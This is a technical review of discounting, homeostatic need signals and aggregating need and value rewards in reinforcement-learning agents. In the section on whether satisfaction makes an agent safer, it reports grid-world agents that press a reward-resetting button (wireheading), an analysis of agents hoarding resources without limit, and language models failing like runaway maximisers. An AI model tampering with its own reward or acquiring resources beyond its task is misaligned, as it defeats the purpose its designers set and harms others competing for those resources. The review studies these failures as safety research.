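*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* describes an agent that discounts as people and animals seem to. It multiplies a reward delayed by t steps by roughly 1/(1 + kt), where k sets the steepness. This hyperbolic curve falls quickly at first and slowly later, and a mixture of discount factors can reproduce it. For example, the average of γᵗ over all γ between 0 and 1 is exactly 1/(1 + t), the curve for k = 1. An agent can therefore learn an ordinary value estimate for each of several discount factors and add them with suitable weights.

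Discounting by a fixed γ amounts to assuming that the agent survives each step with probability γ. If the agent doesn't know how dangerous its surroundings are, and small risks are more likely than large ones, the right discount can instead be hyperbolic.

*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* tests this in Pathworld, where the agent chooses once among several paths. Path i gives a reward of i after i² steps, so the fifth path gives a reward of 5 after 25 steps. Each episode has its own unknown level of danger. When the agent assumed the correct distribution of danger levels, its estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single discount factor.

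The hyperbolic agent's advantage mostly disappears when its assumption about the danger is wrong. With k at half its true value, the error was 0.814, worse than the best single γ. When the danger followed a uniform distribution instead, the errors were 0.235 for the hyperbolic agent and 0.266 for γ = 0.975. The paper concludes that hyperbolic discounting is still preferable, but a well-chosen single discount factor comes close.

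On Atari games, the team gave a strong existing agent called Rainbow one head per discount factor and had it act on the hyperbolic mixture. This improved performance on 14 of 19 games, with three runs per game. A version that learned all the horizons but acted on only one did nearly as well, so the gain came mostly from training the shared network on the extra predictions rather than from acting on several horizons. Likewise, if adding a second head improves a two-signal agent's performance, the head may be helping to train the shared network rather than acting as a motive. *When should agents explore?* raises the same concern about its curiosity head.

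The extra heads also caused problems with prioritised replay, a technique in which the agent revisits the experiences that its estimates got most wrong. Averaging the errors over all the heads hurt performance on four of ten games. Using only the errors of the longest-horizon head looked better in preliminary runs. An agent with separate signals for needs and values would also have to choose which errors to prioritise by, because the same experience can produce a large error for one signal and a small one for the other.

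### Noise and learning speed

Learning over a long horizon is harder, and the later work is mostly about how much harder it is and what to do about it. If every reward carries independent random noise of the same size, the noise in the return is about 1.15 times that of a single reward at γ = 0.5 and 7.1 times at γ = 0.99. That favours short horizons, but a low γ also shrinks distant rewards until they are hard to distinguish from the noise. At γ = 0.4, a fruit ten steps away is worth about 0.0001 of its full reward. When Laroche and colleagues added noise to the rewards in Pac-Boy, the short-horizon agent could no longer detect distant fruit reliably. The agent that evaluated its actual behaviour at γ = 0.9 did better, even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

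According to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), deep-learning agents generally train more stably with a lower discount factor, even when the real objective has no discounting. Engineers therefore often choose γ to keep training stable. In a two-signal agent, however, γ_l is also supposed to represent how far ahead the agent's values reach, so lowering it from 0.999 to 0.99 to stabilize training would cut the horizon from 1,000 steps to 100.

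*Short-to-Long* (2026) tries to combine the stability of small discount factors with a long horizon. It trains some learners with small discount factors and passes their features to a long-horizon learner, while preventing that learner's errors from altering the features. Small discount factors should make training more stable because each estimate is learned from other estimates that keep changing, and the effect of a change k steps away is multiplied by γᵏ. A change ten steps away therefore affects a learner with γ = 0.9 only 39 per cent as much as one with γ = 0.99. The experiments use Atari games with a single reward. It is unclear whether the method would suit separate rewards for needs and values, since features that predict shelter may be of little use for predicting honesty.

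Long-horizon estimates can be least reliable for comparing actions, which is what a two-signal agent uses them for. *From Outcomes to Steps* (2026) tests this with language-model agents on many-step tasks. It samples several next actions from the same point in a task, plays each one out repeatedly, and checks whether the learned estimates rank the actions in the same order as the results. The ranking gets worse the further the decision is from the end of the task, and it is close to chance for the most distant decisions. In the running example, the appointment has a Q_l of 9 and filing the papers has 8. An estimator of that quality could easily reverse them, and an agent that gives values strict priority would then act on the error.

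Discounting also has a drawback in tasks that take many steps. *ProCredit* (2026) calculates that, when γ = 0.95, each additional turn in a language agent's work reduces the credit for earlier turns by 5 per cent of the discounted reward still to come. The reduction for ten additional turns is about 40 per cent. In training, the models learned to use fewer turns, and they lost accuracy mainly on medium and hard tasks. A need signal with γ_s = 0.5 would discount far more steeply. One extra step before reaching a bed would halve the bed's discounted value, so filing papers first would greatly reduce that value.

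Separate estimates can be easier to learn. In a small fruit-collecting test, Laroche and colleagues trained a network on 1,000 examples and found that it learned separate scores for each fruit faster than their sum, and the sum faster than the return of the best overall route. The separate scores are simpler because each depends only on the distance to one fruit. But they also leave out conflicts between fruits, so an agent that uses them may freeze. Burda and colleagues found no benefit from two heads, so the two results together are only weak evidence that two heads speed up learning in general.

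### Changing the horizon after training

How far ahead a person plans can change overnight, for example when a deadline appears, and retraining an agent each time would be slow. *Hyperparameter Trajectory Inference with Conditional Lagrangian Optimal Transport* (2026) proposes a way to adjust a trained agent's discount factor without retraining it. Its example is a system for managing type 2 diabetes, whose user might want tight control of blood sugar before an important event and a more cautious approach at other times. A group at Indiana University replaces the single expected return with a timeline of when rewards are expected to arrive, detailed for the near future and coarser further out. The agent can then weigh the same timeline differently when its deadline moves.

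*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) goes further and lets a designer choose the shape of the discounting separately from the agent's attitude to risk. All three methods allow more flexibility in how an agent weighs time than a fixed γ_s and γ_l, but they don't separate needs from values. Meinert and colleagues list ten goals for agents that keep learning throughout their lives. One is the broader ability to weigh delays, competing objectives and risks, and to revise those trade-offs as priorities change. They know of no published evaluation in which one agent meets all ten goals.

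### Putting the signals on one scale

The two estimates can differ in size just because their discount factors differ. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 2 at γ = 0.5 and to 100 at γ = 0.99. If an agent adds Q_s and Q_l, a steady reward for its values therefore counts fifty times as much as an equal steady reward for its needs. Multiplying each return by 1 − γ corrects this for steady rewards but creates the opposite problem for single ones. An immediate reward of 10 becomes 5 in the need estimate and 0.1 in the value estimate.

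Burda and colleagues used a novelty reward whose size varied from game to game and shrank during training, so they divided it by a running estimate of how much the novelty return had recently varied. This works for curiosity, where only the relative novelty of a screen matters, but it could be harmful for needs. Months of severe hunger would produce large swings in the need return, so the agent would divide by a large number and weaken the signal just when the need was greatest. A fixed scale, set before training, avoids this, but somebody has to decide how large a need reward should be for a given level of hunger.

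## How can a need signal express urgency?

A need signal can express urgency by rewarding a meal according to how much it improves the agent's condition. A fixed reward for every meal, say 10, can't represent hunger. A starving agent and a full one earn the same 10, so the full one has no reason to stop eating.

### Reward as relief

The standard way to do this comes from Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps its temperature, blood sugar and so on within narrow limits. Their model describes the body by a list of internal levels h₁, h₂ and so on, each with an ideal level h*, called its *set point*. The *drive* D measures how far the body is from all its set points:

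D(h) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The numbers n and m determine how sharply the drive rises with distance. The reward for an action is the fall in drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

For a single need with a set point of 10 and squared distance, the drive is D = (10 − h)², where h is the current level. At level 2, one unit of food lowers the drive from 64 to 49, a reward of 15. At level 9, it lowers the drive from 1 to 0, a reward of 1. At level 10, it pushes the agent past the set point and raises the drive from 0 to 1, a reward of −1. So the agent stops eating when it is full, without a separate rule.

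Deprivation has the same effect on animals. In experiments where a rat must press a lever more times for each successive portion of food, hungrier rats keep pressing longer before they give up.

Hunger should also grow while the agent does nothing. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) criticises the original model because the internal state stays fixed while the agent is inactive. The usual remedy is to lower each level a little at every step. If the level falls by 1 per step, a step without food brings a penalty of 3 at level 9, where the drive rises from 1 to 4, and a penalty of 17 at level 2, where it rises from 64 to 81. The signal expresses urgency because the penalty for waiting grows as the need goes unmet.

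When n > m > 1, a severe need can reduce the reward for satisfying the others. For example, n = 4 and m = 2 still give squared distance for a single need. An agent whose food level is 3 below its set point then earns 5 for a unit of food if it isn't thirsty. If its water level is also 8 below its set point, the same food earns about 0.5. This resembles Maslow's idea that a badly unmet need crowds out the rest, but it doesn't require a fixed ranking of needs.

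Keramati and Gutkin point out that the theory covers only rewards with a corresponding regulatory system. They leave social rewards and novelty for later work. The theory also doesn't cover most values, because they don't run down as needs do, so the value signal needs a different definition.

### What the rewards add up to

The theory's main mathematical result is that an agent which maximises discounted relief also minimises its discounted drive. If D₀ is the present drive and D₁, D₂, D₃ are the drives after each later step, then

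return = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The agent can't change D₀, so it can raise its return only by keeping the later drives low. The proof covers paths that end at the set point, and it requires γ to be below 1. Without discounting, the return depends only on where the agent starts and ends. Suppose an agent at level 2 can have a full meal now or in ten steps, and doesn't get hungrier in between. At γ = 1 both plans earn 64, while at γ = 0.9 waiting lowers the return to 22. (At γ = 1 the relief reward is a case of potential-based shaping, with minus the drive as each state's score, so it gives the agent no reason to hurry.)

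The formula also helps with the problem of scale. The weights on the later drives add up to 1, so the return is the present drive minus a weighted average of future drives. Q_s therefore cannot exceed the present drive, however long the horizon.

A designer could instead subtract the whole drive from the reward at every step. An agent with only needs would rank its plans in the same order either way, but the differences between plans would be 1/(1−γ_s) times as large, or twice as large at γ_s = 0.5 and a hundred times at γ_s = 0.99. In an agent that also has values, this choice could determine whether needs or values determine what it does.

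### The agent has to sense its own hunger

A unit of food earns a reward of 15 at level 2 and −1 at level 10, but an agent that can't observe its internal level can only learn an average. If it eats half its meals at each level, the average is 7, so it will keep eating when it is full. Standard methods assume that the reward depends only on the present state and action, but for this agent it also depends on when it last ate. Including the internal level in the state fixes this, and *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality* (2024) gives its agents the level as an input.

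Besides knowing the level, the agent sometimes has to judge what a meal will do for it. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals estimate this from taste. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it directly to the stomach, although both reduced thirst. Saccharin causes the opposite error because it tastes like food but has no calories.

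One way to model very tasty food is to add a fixed bonus T to the relief. With squared distance, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the size of the portion. If a unit of food carries a bonus of 4, the agent in the example gets a reward of 3 for eating at level 10 and 1 at level 11, and it stops only at 12. Any fixed reward for satisfying a need will shift the set point in this way. In a two-signal agent, the bonus could come from the value signal, for example if it rewards sharing meals with friends.

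### Curves, weights and thresholds

A need signal can express urgency through a curved drive, a weight that multiplies the size of the outcome and rises with deprivation, or a threshold below which the agent attends only to that need. The table compares the three methods for the same agent. The weight is twice the shortfall, which matches the slope of the squared drive, and the threshold is at level 4.

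| Level | Units of food | Reward from curved drive | Reward from rising weight | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 15 | 16 | Look for food |
| 2 | 5 | 55 | 80 | Look for food |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | No effect |
| 9 | 5 | −15 | 10 | No effect |
| 10 | 1 | −1 | 0 | No effect |

Keramati and Gutkin show that the rising weight is a straight-line approximation to the curved drive. It works well for small portions but overestimates the value of large ones, and it never penalises excess. It may be good enough for a battery, which can't overfill if the charger cuts out. *Human-Inspired Pavlovian and Instrumental Learning for Autonomous Agent Navigation* (2026) uses a motivational signal that rises in a straight line as the battery runs down, and a stronger signal suppresses behaviour that wastes energy.

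In some theories, the agent weights rewards by need only when it chooses an action. It learns what food is worth in a standard condition, then multiplies that value by its current hunger. This saves the agent from learning a separate estimate for every level of hunger, but gives it no reason to prepare for a need it doesn't have yet.

Animals can learn to prepare for a need before it arises. In one experiment, rats received a signal before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day, the signal came without the ethanol and the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. A simulated agent trained on discounted relief learned to do the same.

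A plain threshold has the same weakness as a weight applied at the moment of choice, because both respond only to the current need. In the running example, it is late afternoon and the person isn't cold yet. With a threshold on body temperature, they wouldn't look for a bed until the middle of the night, when the beds may be gone. An agent that learns expected returns from a curved drive can look for one in the afternoon, provided γ_s is high enough for the coming night to affect those returns.

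Thresholds are still useful for keeping an agent from acting on trivial deficits. With a squared drive, an agent just below its set point, at level 9.9, gets a small reward for eating a crumb, so it will eat one if no other action offers more. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) replaces the set point with a preferred range and penalizes the agent for leaving it. The edges of the range can be soft, so that the pressure to act builds gradually.

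### Several needs at once

*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives* (Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways of handling four needs in a small grid world. Each need had its own resource, concentrated in one part of the grid. The agent's internal level of each resource started at 0.5, had a set point of 5 and fell by 0.004 per step, so an agent that settled beside one resource slowly ran out of the other three.

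One agent was a single network whose reward was the fall in a combined drive. The other had a separate network, or module, for each of four needs and took the action with the highest total score across the modules. Both had about 1.09 million parameters and a discount factor of 0.5, the value that had worked best for the single network. They learned during one continuous run of 30,000 steps.

The modular agent needed almost no deliberate exploration. Even when only 1 per cent of its actions were random from nearly the start, it did at least as well as the best single networks, which benefited from a long initial period of random behaviour. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that the modular agent explores anyway, because the need that currently controls its behaviour leads it to places the other modules wouldn't have. The low discount factor probably also kept the agent from freezing between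 its needs, as a low discount factor did in Pac-Boy.

In a second test, one of the four levels was fixed at 20 halfway through the run. The single network lost control of the other three needs and didn't clearly recover, while the modular agent kept them stable. But the two agents differed in their rewards as well as their architectures. The combined drive used n = 4 and m = 2. With one need stuck 15 units from its set point, removing a deviation of 1 in another need earns the single network about 0.002, while the matching module in the modular agent earns 1. The single network may have failed because its reward for the remaining needs had almost vanished. A fairer test would base its reward on the sum of the four separate drives.

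Letting a severe need crowd out others is sensible when the agent can do something about that need, but the same calculation shows a danger when it can't. An agent with an incurable pain, for example, may get almost no reward for eating. The group's later paper, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), links the benefits of modules to the old idea that a person consists of several selves.

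Pihlakas (2024), in *From Homeostasis to Resource Sharing*, built a set of grid worlds to test whether agents can handle goals of this kind safely. In the homeostasis tests, an agent loses points when its food or water level is too low or too high. Pihlakas trained nine agents, combining each of three standard algorithms with three network designs, for 100 trials of about a million steps each. The table gives average scores for tests in which the layout changed between episodes.

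| Agent | Food, no upper limit | Food within a range | Food and drink within ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.85 | −90.75 | −181.76 |
| Best trained agent | 19.88 | −90.68 | −182.10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.95 | −92.75 | −185.50 |
| Handwritten rules | 19.90 | 8.20 | 16.12 |

The trained agents learned to collect unlimited food almost perfectly, but did no better than chance once food had a healthy range. The handwritten rules show that the task is possible. With a fixed layout, the best trained agent improved to −72.91, which is still very poor.

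These results are probably evidence of failed learning rather than overeating. GPT-4o-mini and two of the agents trained on a fixed layout all scored exactly −92.75 with one need and exactly −185.50, twice as much, with two. Agents that overate would have different scores depending on how soon they found the food, while agents that never ate or drank would be expected to have identical scores. GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, had only one trial per test.

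*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested language models in a simplified text format, on tasks that included balancing one need and balancing several. It reports systematic failures that resemble a runaway maximiser, an agent that keeps increasing one quantity at the expense of everything else. This counts against the common assumption that language models are safer because they only predict text. Because the study tested existing models, it bears on whether a model keeps to a bounded goal over many steps, but it doesn't show what would happen if a bounded need signal shaped the model during training.

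### Does satisfaction make an agent safer?

Pihlakas argues that bounded goals give an agent less reason to take extreme actions, because the agent can have enough. *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment* reworks the 2017 blog post where this argument first appeared.

The formula for the return supports part of this claim. A steady reward adds up to more over a longer horizon, but the total reward from relieving a need can't exceed the present drive, which in the example is 64 at level 2 and zero at the set point. That limits what the agent can gain from a harmful act, provided deprivation has a limit. A hungry agent may still gain enough to steal, depending on how much weight its needs have.

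Keramati and Gutkin also simulated 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point and learned by trial and error, moving one unit at a time. None went further than 61 units from the set point in 1,500 trials. Keramati and Gutkin offer this result as an explanation of how animals avoid lethal conditions without ever experiencing them. But 61 units is about twice the starting distance, and if a distance of 45 had been fatal, at least one agent would have died.

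*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tested whether a limit on reward protects a need signal from abuse. The agents had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world. They also had artificial needs to see new views, pick things up and open doors. These needs grew over time, and doing the task relieved them. Some agents had a button that reset all three needs to zero.

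Metoyer proves that no strategy, with or without the button, can earn more than 0.75 from the needs in one episode. Reaching the goal earns a separate reward of up to 1. On each of the 200 layouts checked, some route to the goal earned more than abandoning the task could. With the button available, the best strategy was to press it once or twice and still reach the goal.

The agents didn't find that strategy. They learned the task in 2 of 80 runs with the button and 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the button and all 20 without it. In one comparison, agents with no need signal succeeded in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs and a button succeeded in only 1. When each press carried a penalty of 0.1, agents learned the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they learned it in only 3 of 20.

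Metoyer calls this wireheading, the term for an agent that tampers with its own reward. But the agents' behaviour stayed close to random, so they don't seem to have learned to favour the button. An agent that picks at random among seven actions presses the button about once every seven steps, which keeps its needs close to zero. At the slower of the two growth rates, picking up the key then earns about 0.002 instead of 0.25 at the start of an episode. This would explain why the needs stopped guiding the agents, though not why they did worse than agents without needs. The experiments used one learning algorithm, two small tasks and a single combined reward, so an agent with separate estimates might behave differently. But they show that limiting the reward isn't enough to keep the signal tied to its purpose.

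Another objection applies to agents that learn perfectly. An agent that is full today may be hungry tomorrow, so it has a reason to keep acquiring resources to protect its set point. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that its food supply will fail in ten steps, at a loss of 64, and that each store of food it builds divides this chance by ten. At γ_s = 0.99, the first store is worth about 5.2, the second 0.52 and the third 0.05. The benefit never reaches zero, so an agent that can build stores without effort never stops. With an effort penalty of 0.1 per store, it stops after two.

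At γ_s = 0.5, the first store is worth only 0.006, so the agent builds none. The short horizon that makes an agent neglect a chronic illness also discourages hoarding, so raising γ_s to correct the neglect restores the incentive to hoard.

A penalty for overeating doesn't prevent hoarding, because it applies to the food an agent eats, not the food it stores. Pihlakas recommends diminishing returns for open-ended goals such as collecting gold, which would slow hoarding without ending it. In the pandemic simulation ASSOCC, food beyond a full reserve brought no further satisfaction, but an agent that plans ahead could still spend its effort guarding the reserve. In the example, the penalty for building stops the agent, and that penalty has to include the harm to other people who need the same food.

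## What goes wrong when the two signals are added?

The simplest aggregation rule is the weighted sum. With a fixed weight w on needs, the agent takes the action with the highest total:

⊕(Q_s, Q_l) = w × Q_s + Q_l

Only the ratio between the two weights affects the choice, so the weight on values can be fixed at 1. The weighted sum is easy to compute and follows from fairly mild assumptions about rational preference. But a large enough need can outweigh any violation of the agent's values. And when the two signals have different discount factors, the agent can make a sensible plan every day and never carry it out.

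### Every violation has a price

In the running example, filing the papers and then queueing for a bed scores highest when the two signals have equal weights. It scores 14, compared with 12 for the bed, 10 for the registration appointment and −8 for theft. Changing the weights can change which option scores highest.

| Need weight w | Choice |
|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Attend the registration appointment |
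| 0.2 to 1.5 | File the papers, then queue for a bed |
| 1.5 to 11 | Take a bed now |
| Above 11 | Steal |

At a need weight of 3, for instance, the bed has the highest total, with 32 points against 26 for filing. Theft scores 2 points higher than the bed on needs and 22 points lower on values, so its total exceeds the bed's once each point of need counts for more than 11 points of values.

A weight well below 11 prevents stealing only while urgency stays low enough, because urgency changes the numbers in the needs column. If a cold spell multiplies all of them by u, the effect is the same as multiplying the weight w by u, so the agent steals whenever w × u exceeds 11. With a weight of 1, this takes an elevenfold rise in urgency, and with a weight of 0.1, it takes a 110-fold rise. If urgency can grow without limit, no positive weight rules out stealing.

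A cap on urgency makes a safe weight possible, but that weight leads to worse choices on ordinary nights. If urgency can reach 60 times its usual level, a weight of 0.18 is just enough to rule out theft. At the usual level, the same weight makes the agent choose the registration appointment, and the person goes without a bed.

The weighted sum can also rule out compromises. Suppose the offices are slower, so that filing and then queueing returns 5 on each signal instead of 6 and 8. This plan now scores higher than the bed only if w is below 0.6, and higher than the appointment only if w is above 1. No weight meets both conditions, so the agent never chooses the one option that does a fair amount for both needs and values.

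### Play today, work tomorrow

These faults would exist even if both signals had the same discount factor. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) describes another that arises only when the discount factors differ.

His agent chooses every day between work and play. Play brings an immediate reward of 0.5 on a signal with a discount factor of 0.5, which stands in for the need signal. Work brings 0.3 on a signal with a discount factor of 0.9, which stands in for the value signal. The agent weights both signals at 1, and its situation is the same every day.

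| Plan | Calculation | Total return |
|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0.3 / (1 − 0.9) | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.5 + 0.9 × 3 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 0.75 + 0.81 × 3 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and work from tomorrow on. But the next day, the agent's calculation gives the same answer, so it plays every day and ends up with 1.00, the worst result in the table.

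The agent's preference between working and playing on a given day reverses overnight. Today, playing tomorrow is worth 0.25 and working tomorrow is worth 0.27, so the agent plans to work. When tomorrow comes, playing is worth 0.5 and working is worth 0.3. On the day itself, playing is always worth 0.2 more, because neither reward is delayed and the choice has no effect on later days.

Better prediction doesn't fix this. If the agent estimates its returns from what it will actually do, which fixed the agent that waited forever, it will predict that it plays every day. Playing today is then worth 1.00 and working today is worth 0.80. The gap is still 0.2, so the agent plays even though it now predicts its own behavior correctly.

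The problem in this example occurs across a range of rewards. With a work reward of 0.3, any play reward between 0.3 and 1.5 produces an agent that plays forever, even though it would rate working forever more highly.

The missing property is *dynamic consistency*, which means that the plan an agent prefers today is still the one it prefers tomorrow. An agent whose two signals share a discount factor has this property, because a day's delay shrinks both returns in the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. People often lack it. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, Hennes and colleagues, 2023) cites a laboratory finding that people prefer $50 in three years and three weeks to $20 in three years, yet prefer $20 now to $50 in three weeks. An agent meant to simulate people accurately may therefore need the same inconsistency, including a tendency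 to procrastinate.

Play in this example isn't quite a need, because its reward is 0.5 no matter how much the agent has already played. If playing satisfied the agent for a while, and a second day of play gave a reward below 0.3, the agent would work on the second day as planned. Needs that stay satisfied are less likely to cause the problem. But hunger and cold come back every evening, so a person who puts off registering to find a meal may face much the same comparison each day.

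### Why no fixed weights will do

It would be natural to blame the equal weights. Pitis proves something more general, starting from four conditions that an aggregation rule might reasonably have to meet:

- Each signal ranks the agent's prospects coherently, and so does the agent as a whole. Preferences don't run in circles. Mixing two prospects with the same third one, at the same odds, doesn't reverse their order. And if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.
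- The agent is dynamically consistent, and so is each signal taken by itself.
- If both signals are indifferent between two plans, the agent is indifferent too. (Economists call this Pareto indifference.)
- The rule works for any coherent pair of signals, including pairs with different discount factors, and each signal is able to affect the result.

No rule meets all four if the agent has at least three distinct policies, none of which is a random mixture of the other two.

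The proof combines two older theorems. The economist John Harsanyi showed in 1955 that coherent preferences with Pareto indifference lead to a weighted sum, with the same weights in every situation. Pitis showed in earlier work that coherent preferences with dynamic consistency lead to the usual formula for a return, which is today's reward plus a discount factor times the return from tomorrow on. The agent as a whole must therefore have a discount factor of its own, γ_Σ (the sigma stands for "sum"). The contradiction comes from applying the two theorems in different orders.

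Suppose the agent is about to take an action and then follow one of two plans. From tomorrow on, the plans score equally on needs, but one scores higher on values by an amount D. Pitis constructs such a pair from three plans whose ranking on needs is the reverse of their ranking on values. One of the pair is the middle plan, and the other is a random choice between the top and bottom plans, with the odds set so that it scores the same as the middle plan on needs. He picks the ranking so that the two don't also score equally on values.

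How strongly does the agent prefer the better plan today? The reward for the first action is the same either way, so it cancels. Let w_l be the weight on values. If the agent discounts each signal and then adds, the difference today is

w_l × γ_l × D

If it adds the signals and then discounts the total, the difference is

γ_Σ × w_l × D

Both expressions describe the same preference, so γ_Σ must equal γ_l. The same argument, applied to two plans that are equally good under the *value* signal, shows that γ_Σ must also equal γ_s. Both can hold only if γ_s and γ_l are equal. In the work and play example, the agent would need a discount factor of 0.9 for decisions that depend on work and 0.5 for decisions that depend on play.

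When the discount factors are equal, the same reasoning supports adding the signals. Pitis complains that earlier researchers who studied merging tasks, including Laroche and colleagues in their multi-advisor work, assumed equal discount factors without justification. He also extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random but favour higher-scoring actions, as language models do. He justifies this extension on practical grounds and doesn't claim that such agents are rational.

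A designer can avoid this problem by giving up one of the conditions. The procrastinating agent violates dynamic consistency. Giving one signal strict priority violates the part of the coherence condition about gambles, since no chance of a gain on the lower-priority signal can make up for a loss on the higher-priority one. Pitis keeps all four conditions and instead drops the background assumption that the agent's preferences don't depend on what has already happened.

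This means giving up *Markovian* rewards, which depend only on the present state and action. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found tasks that no such reward can express. In one example, an agent has two actions in each of two states, so there are four possible policies. A designer considers three of them equally good and the fourth unacceptable, but any Markovian reward that makes those three the best policies makes the fourth equally good. In Pitis's case, each reward is Markovian on its own, and the problem appears only when the agent combines them.

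### Weights that shrink

To play once and then work, the agent has to track how much time has passed or what it has done. In Pitis's method, the agent does this by multiplying the weight on each signal by that signal's own discount factor after every step.

| Day | Weight on play | Weight on work | Play today | Work today | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Play |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.27 | Work |
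| 3 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.24 | Work |
| 11 | 0.001 | 0.35 | 0.0005 | 0.10 | Work |

On day 2, the agent uses the same figures it used on day 1 to plan for day 2, so it still agrees with its original plan. Pitis proves that shrinking weights of this kind satisfy all four conditions.

In practice the agent needs one extra number per signal. The number starts at 1, and at each step the agent multiplies it by the signal's discount factor divided by γ_Σ. The current weight on the signal is the original weight times this number. If the agent includes these numbers in its state, its combined reward becomes Markovian again and standard learning methods apply. Storing the whole history instead would be hopeless, because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. (When the discount factors never change, a clock would be enough. The extra numbers are more useful when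 discounting depends on the state or the action, which Pitis allows.)

Operations researchers had studied sums of this kind decades earlier. In *Mixed Criteria*, Feinberg and Shwartz describe using two discount factors, one of them close to 1, for an agent with a short-term and a long-term goal. They also turn the problem into a standard one by adding time to the state. The main results are in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* (1994), where the objective remains the sum as calculated at the start. A policy that ignores the time may fall well short of the best return, even with finitely many states and actions. But such a finite problem always has a best policy that depends only on the state and the time, and that stops changing after a finite number of steps. Playing once and then working is a policy of this type, and it earns 3.20, compared with 3.00 for the best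 policy that ignores the time.

What the policy settles into matters a great deal for needs. Carmon (2007), in *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions*, a review of this theory, explains that after some step every action in an optimal policy must also be optimal for the most slowly discounted signal alone. Carmon and Shwartz (2008), in *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, give a formula for a step by which this must have happened. With two signals, it is the first n for which

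(γ_s / γ_l)ⁿ × (largest possible difference in need return) < (smallest loss from a single wrong action on the value signal)

In the work and play example, the largest difference in return from play is 1 and a day without work loses 0.3, so n is 3. This is only an upper limit, and the agent actually switches after one step. From then on, the need signal can only break ties between actions that are equally good for values. A weighted sum that the agent fixes on the first day therefore becomes a strict priority for values, whatever weight the designer gave to needs.

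A designer might prefer to use the long-run average reward per step for values instead of discounting them. *A Weighted Markov Decision Process* studies a weighted combination of a discounted reward and such an average, and finds that fixed policies can again do worse than ones that change over time. Feinberg and Shwartz add that a best policy may not exist. The work and play example shows how this happens. Playing for any finite number of days before starting work leaves the long-run average from work at 0.3, so playing for one more day is always better. But an agent that never stops playing has an average of 0. For this reason among others, Feinberg and Shwartz find it easier to work with two discount factors.

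### A test on Atari games

Experiments on agents with one reward provide some evidence for shrinking weights. The hyperbolic agent described earlier combines its estimates with fixed weights. According to *Decoupling Time and Risk*, this is incoherent, because the agent restarts its plan at every step as if no time had passed. The paper instead makes each weight proportional to its original size times γᵗ, where t is the number of steps since the start and γ is the discount factor for that estimate. This is the same correction as Pitis's.

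The agent with changing weights did better than the one with fixed weights in 39 of 50 Atari games. The mean improvement was about 40 per cent and the median about 18 per cent, so a minority of games with large gains pulled up the mean. Each result comes from three runs of 40 million frames, a fifth of the usual length. Another agent, which was given the time but kept its weights fixed, did considerably worse than the agent with changing weights. This suggests that access to the time doesn't account for the gain.

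Consistency may not explain all of the result either. As the weights change, the longest horizon gradually takes over, and a longer horizon could help in many games for reasons other than keeping to a plan. The result is also little guide to what happens with needs, because an Atari agent still pursues the same points after its short horizons fade, giving more weight to later ones, whereas a two-signal agent stops looking for food when its need signal fades.

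### Three ways to make a person consistent

Armstrong (2017) worried mainly about fading needs in an earlier discussion of the problem, *Resolving human inconsistency in a simple model*. He describes a person who has a long-term reward and a short-term reward (such as food, sex or drugs), each with its own discount factor, and who adds them up again at every step. He considers three ways of making this person consistent and isn't satisfied with any of them.

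One option is to freeze the reward, so that today's sum remains the objective. This has the same effect on choices as Pitis's shrinking weights. Armstrong objects that it amounts to forgetting about the short-term reward. With a discount factor of 0.9 for values and 0.5 for needs, the weight on needs relative to values falls by a factor of 1.8 per step, or about 357 over ten steps.

Suppose the person in the running example faces the same four options every evening and starts with equal weights. For three evenings they file papers and queue for a bed. On the fourth, the relative weight on needs is 0.17, so they go to the appointment, and they never look for a bed again, even though one successful registration should be enough. A need that grows more urgent could delay this switch, but not for long, because if the person's condition gets steadily worse, a squared drive grows only with the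 square of the time, while the weight on needs shrinks exponentially.

Vanessa Kosoy replied to Armstrong that freezing seems correct by definition, because an agent designing its successor today will rate most highly a design that pursues what the agent wants today. This seems right, but it only gives an agent a reason to freeze its weights when it gets the chance. A designer can't use it to choose which day's weights to freeze, because an agent that hasn't yet frozen its reward could use the same argument tomorrow, with tomorrow's weights, and would reach a different result.

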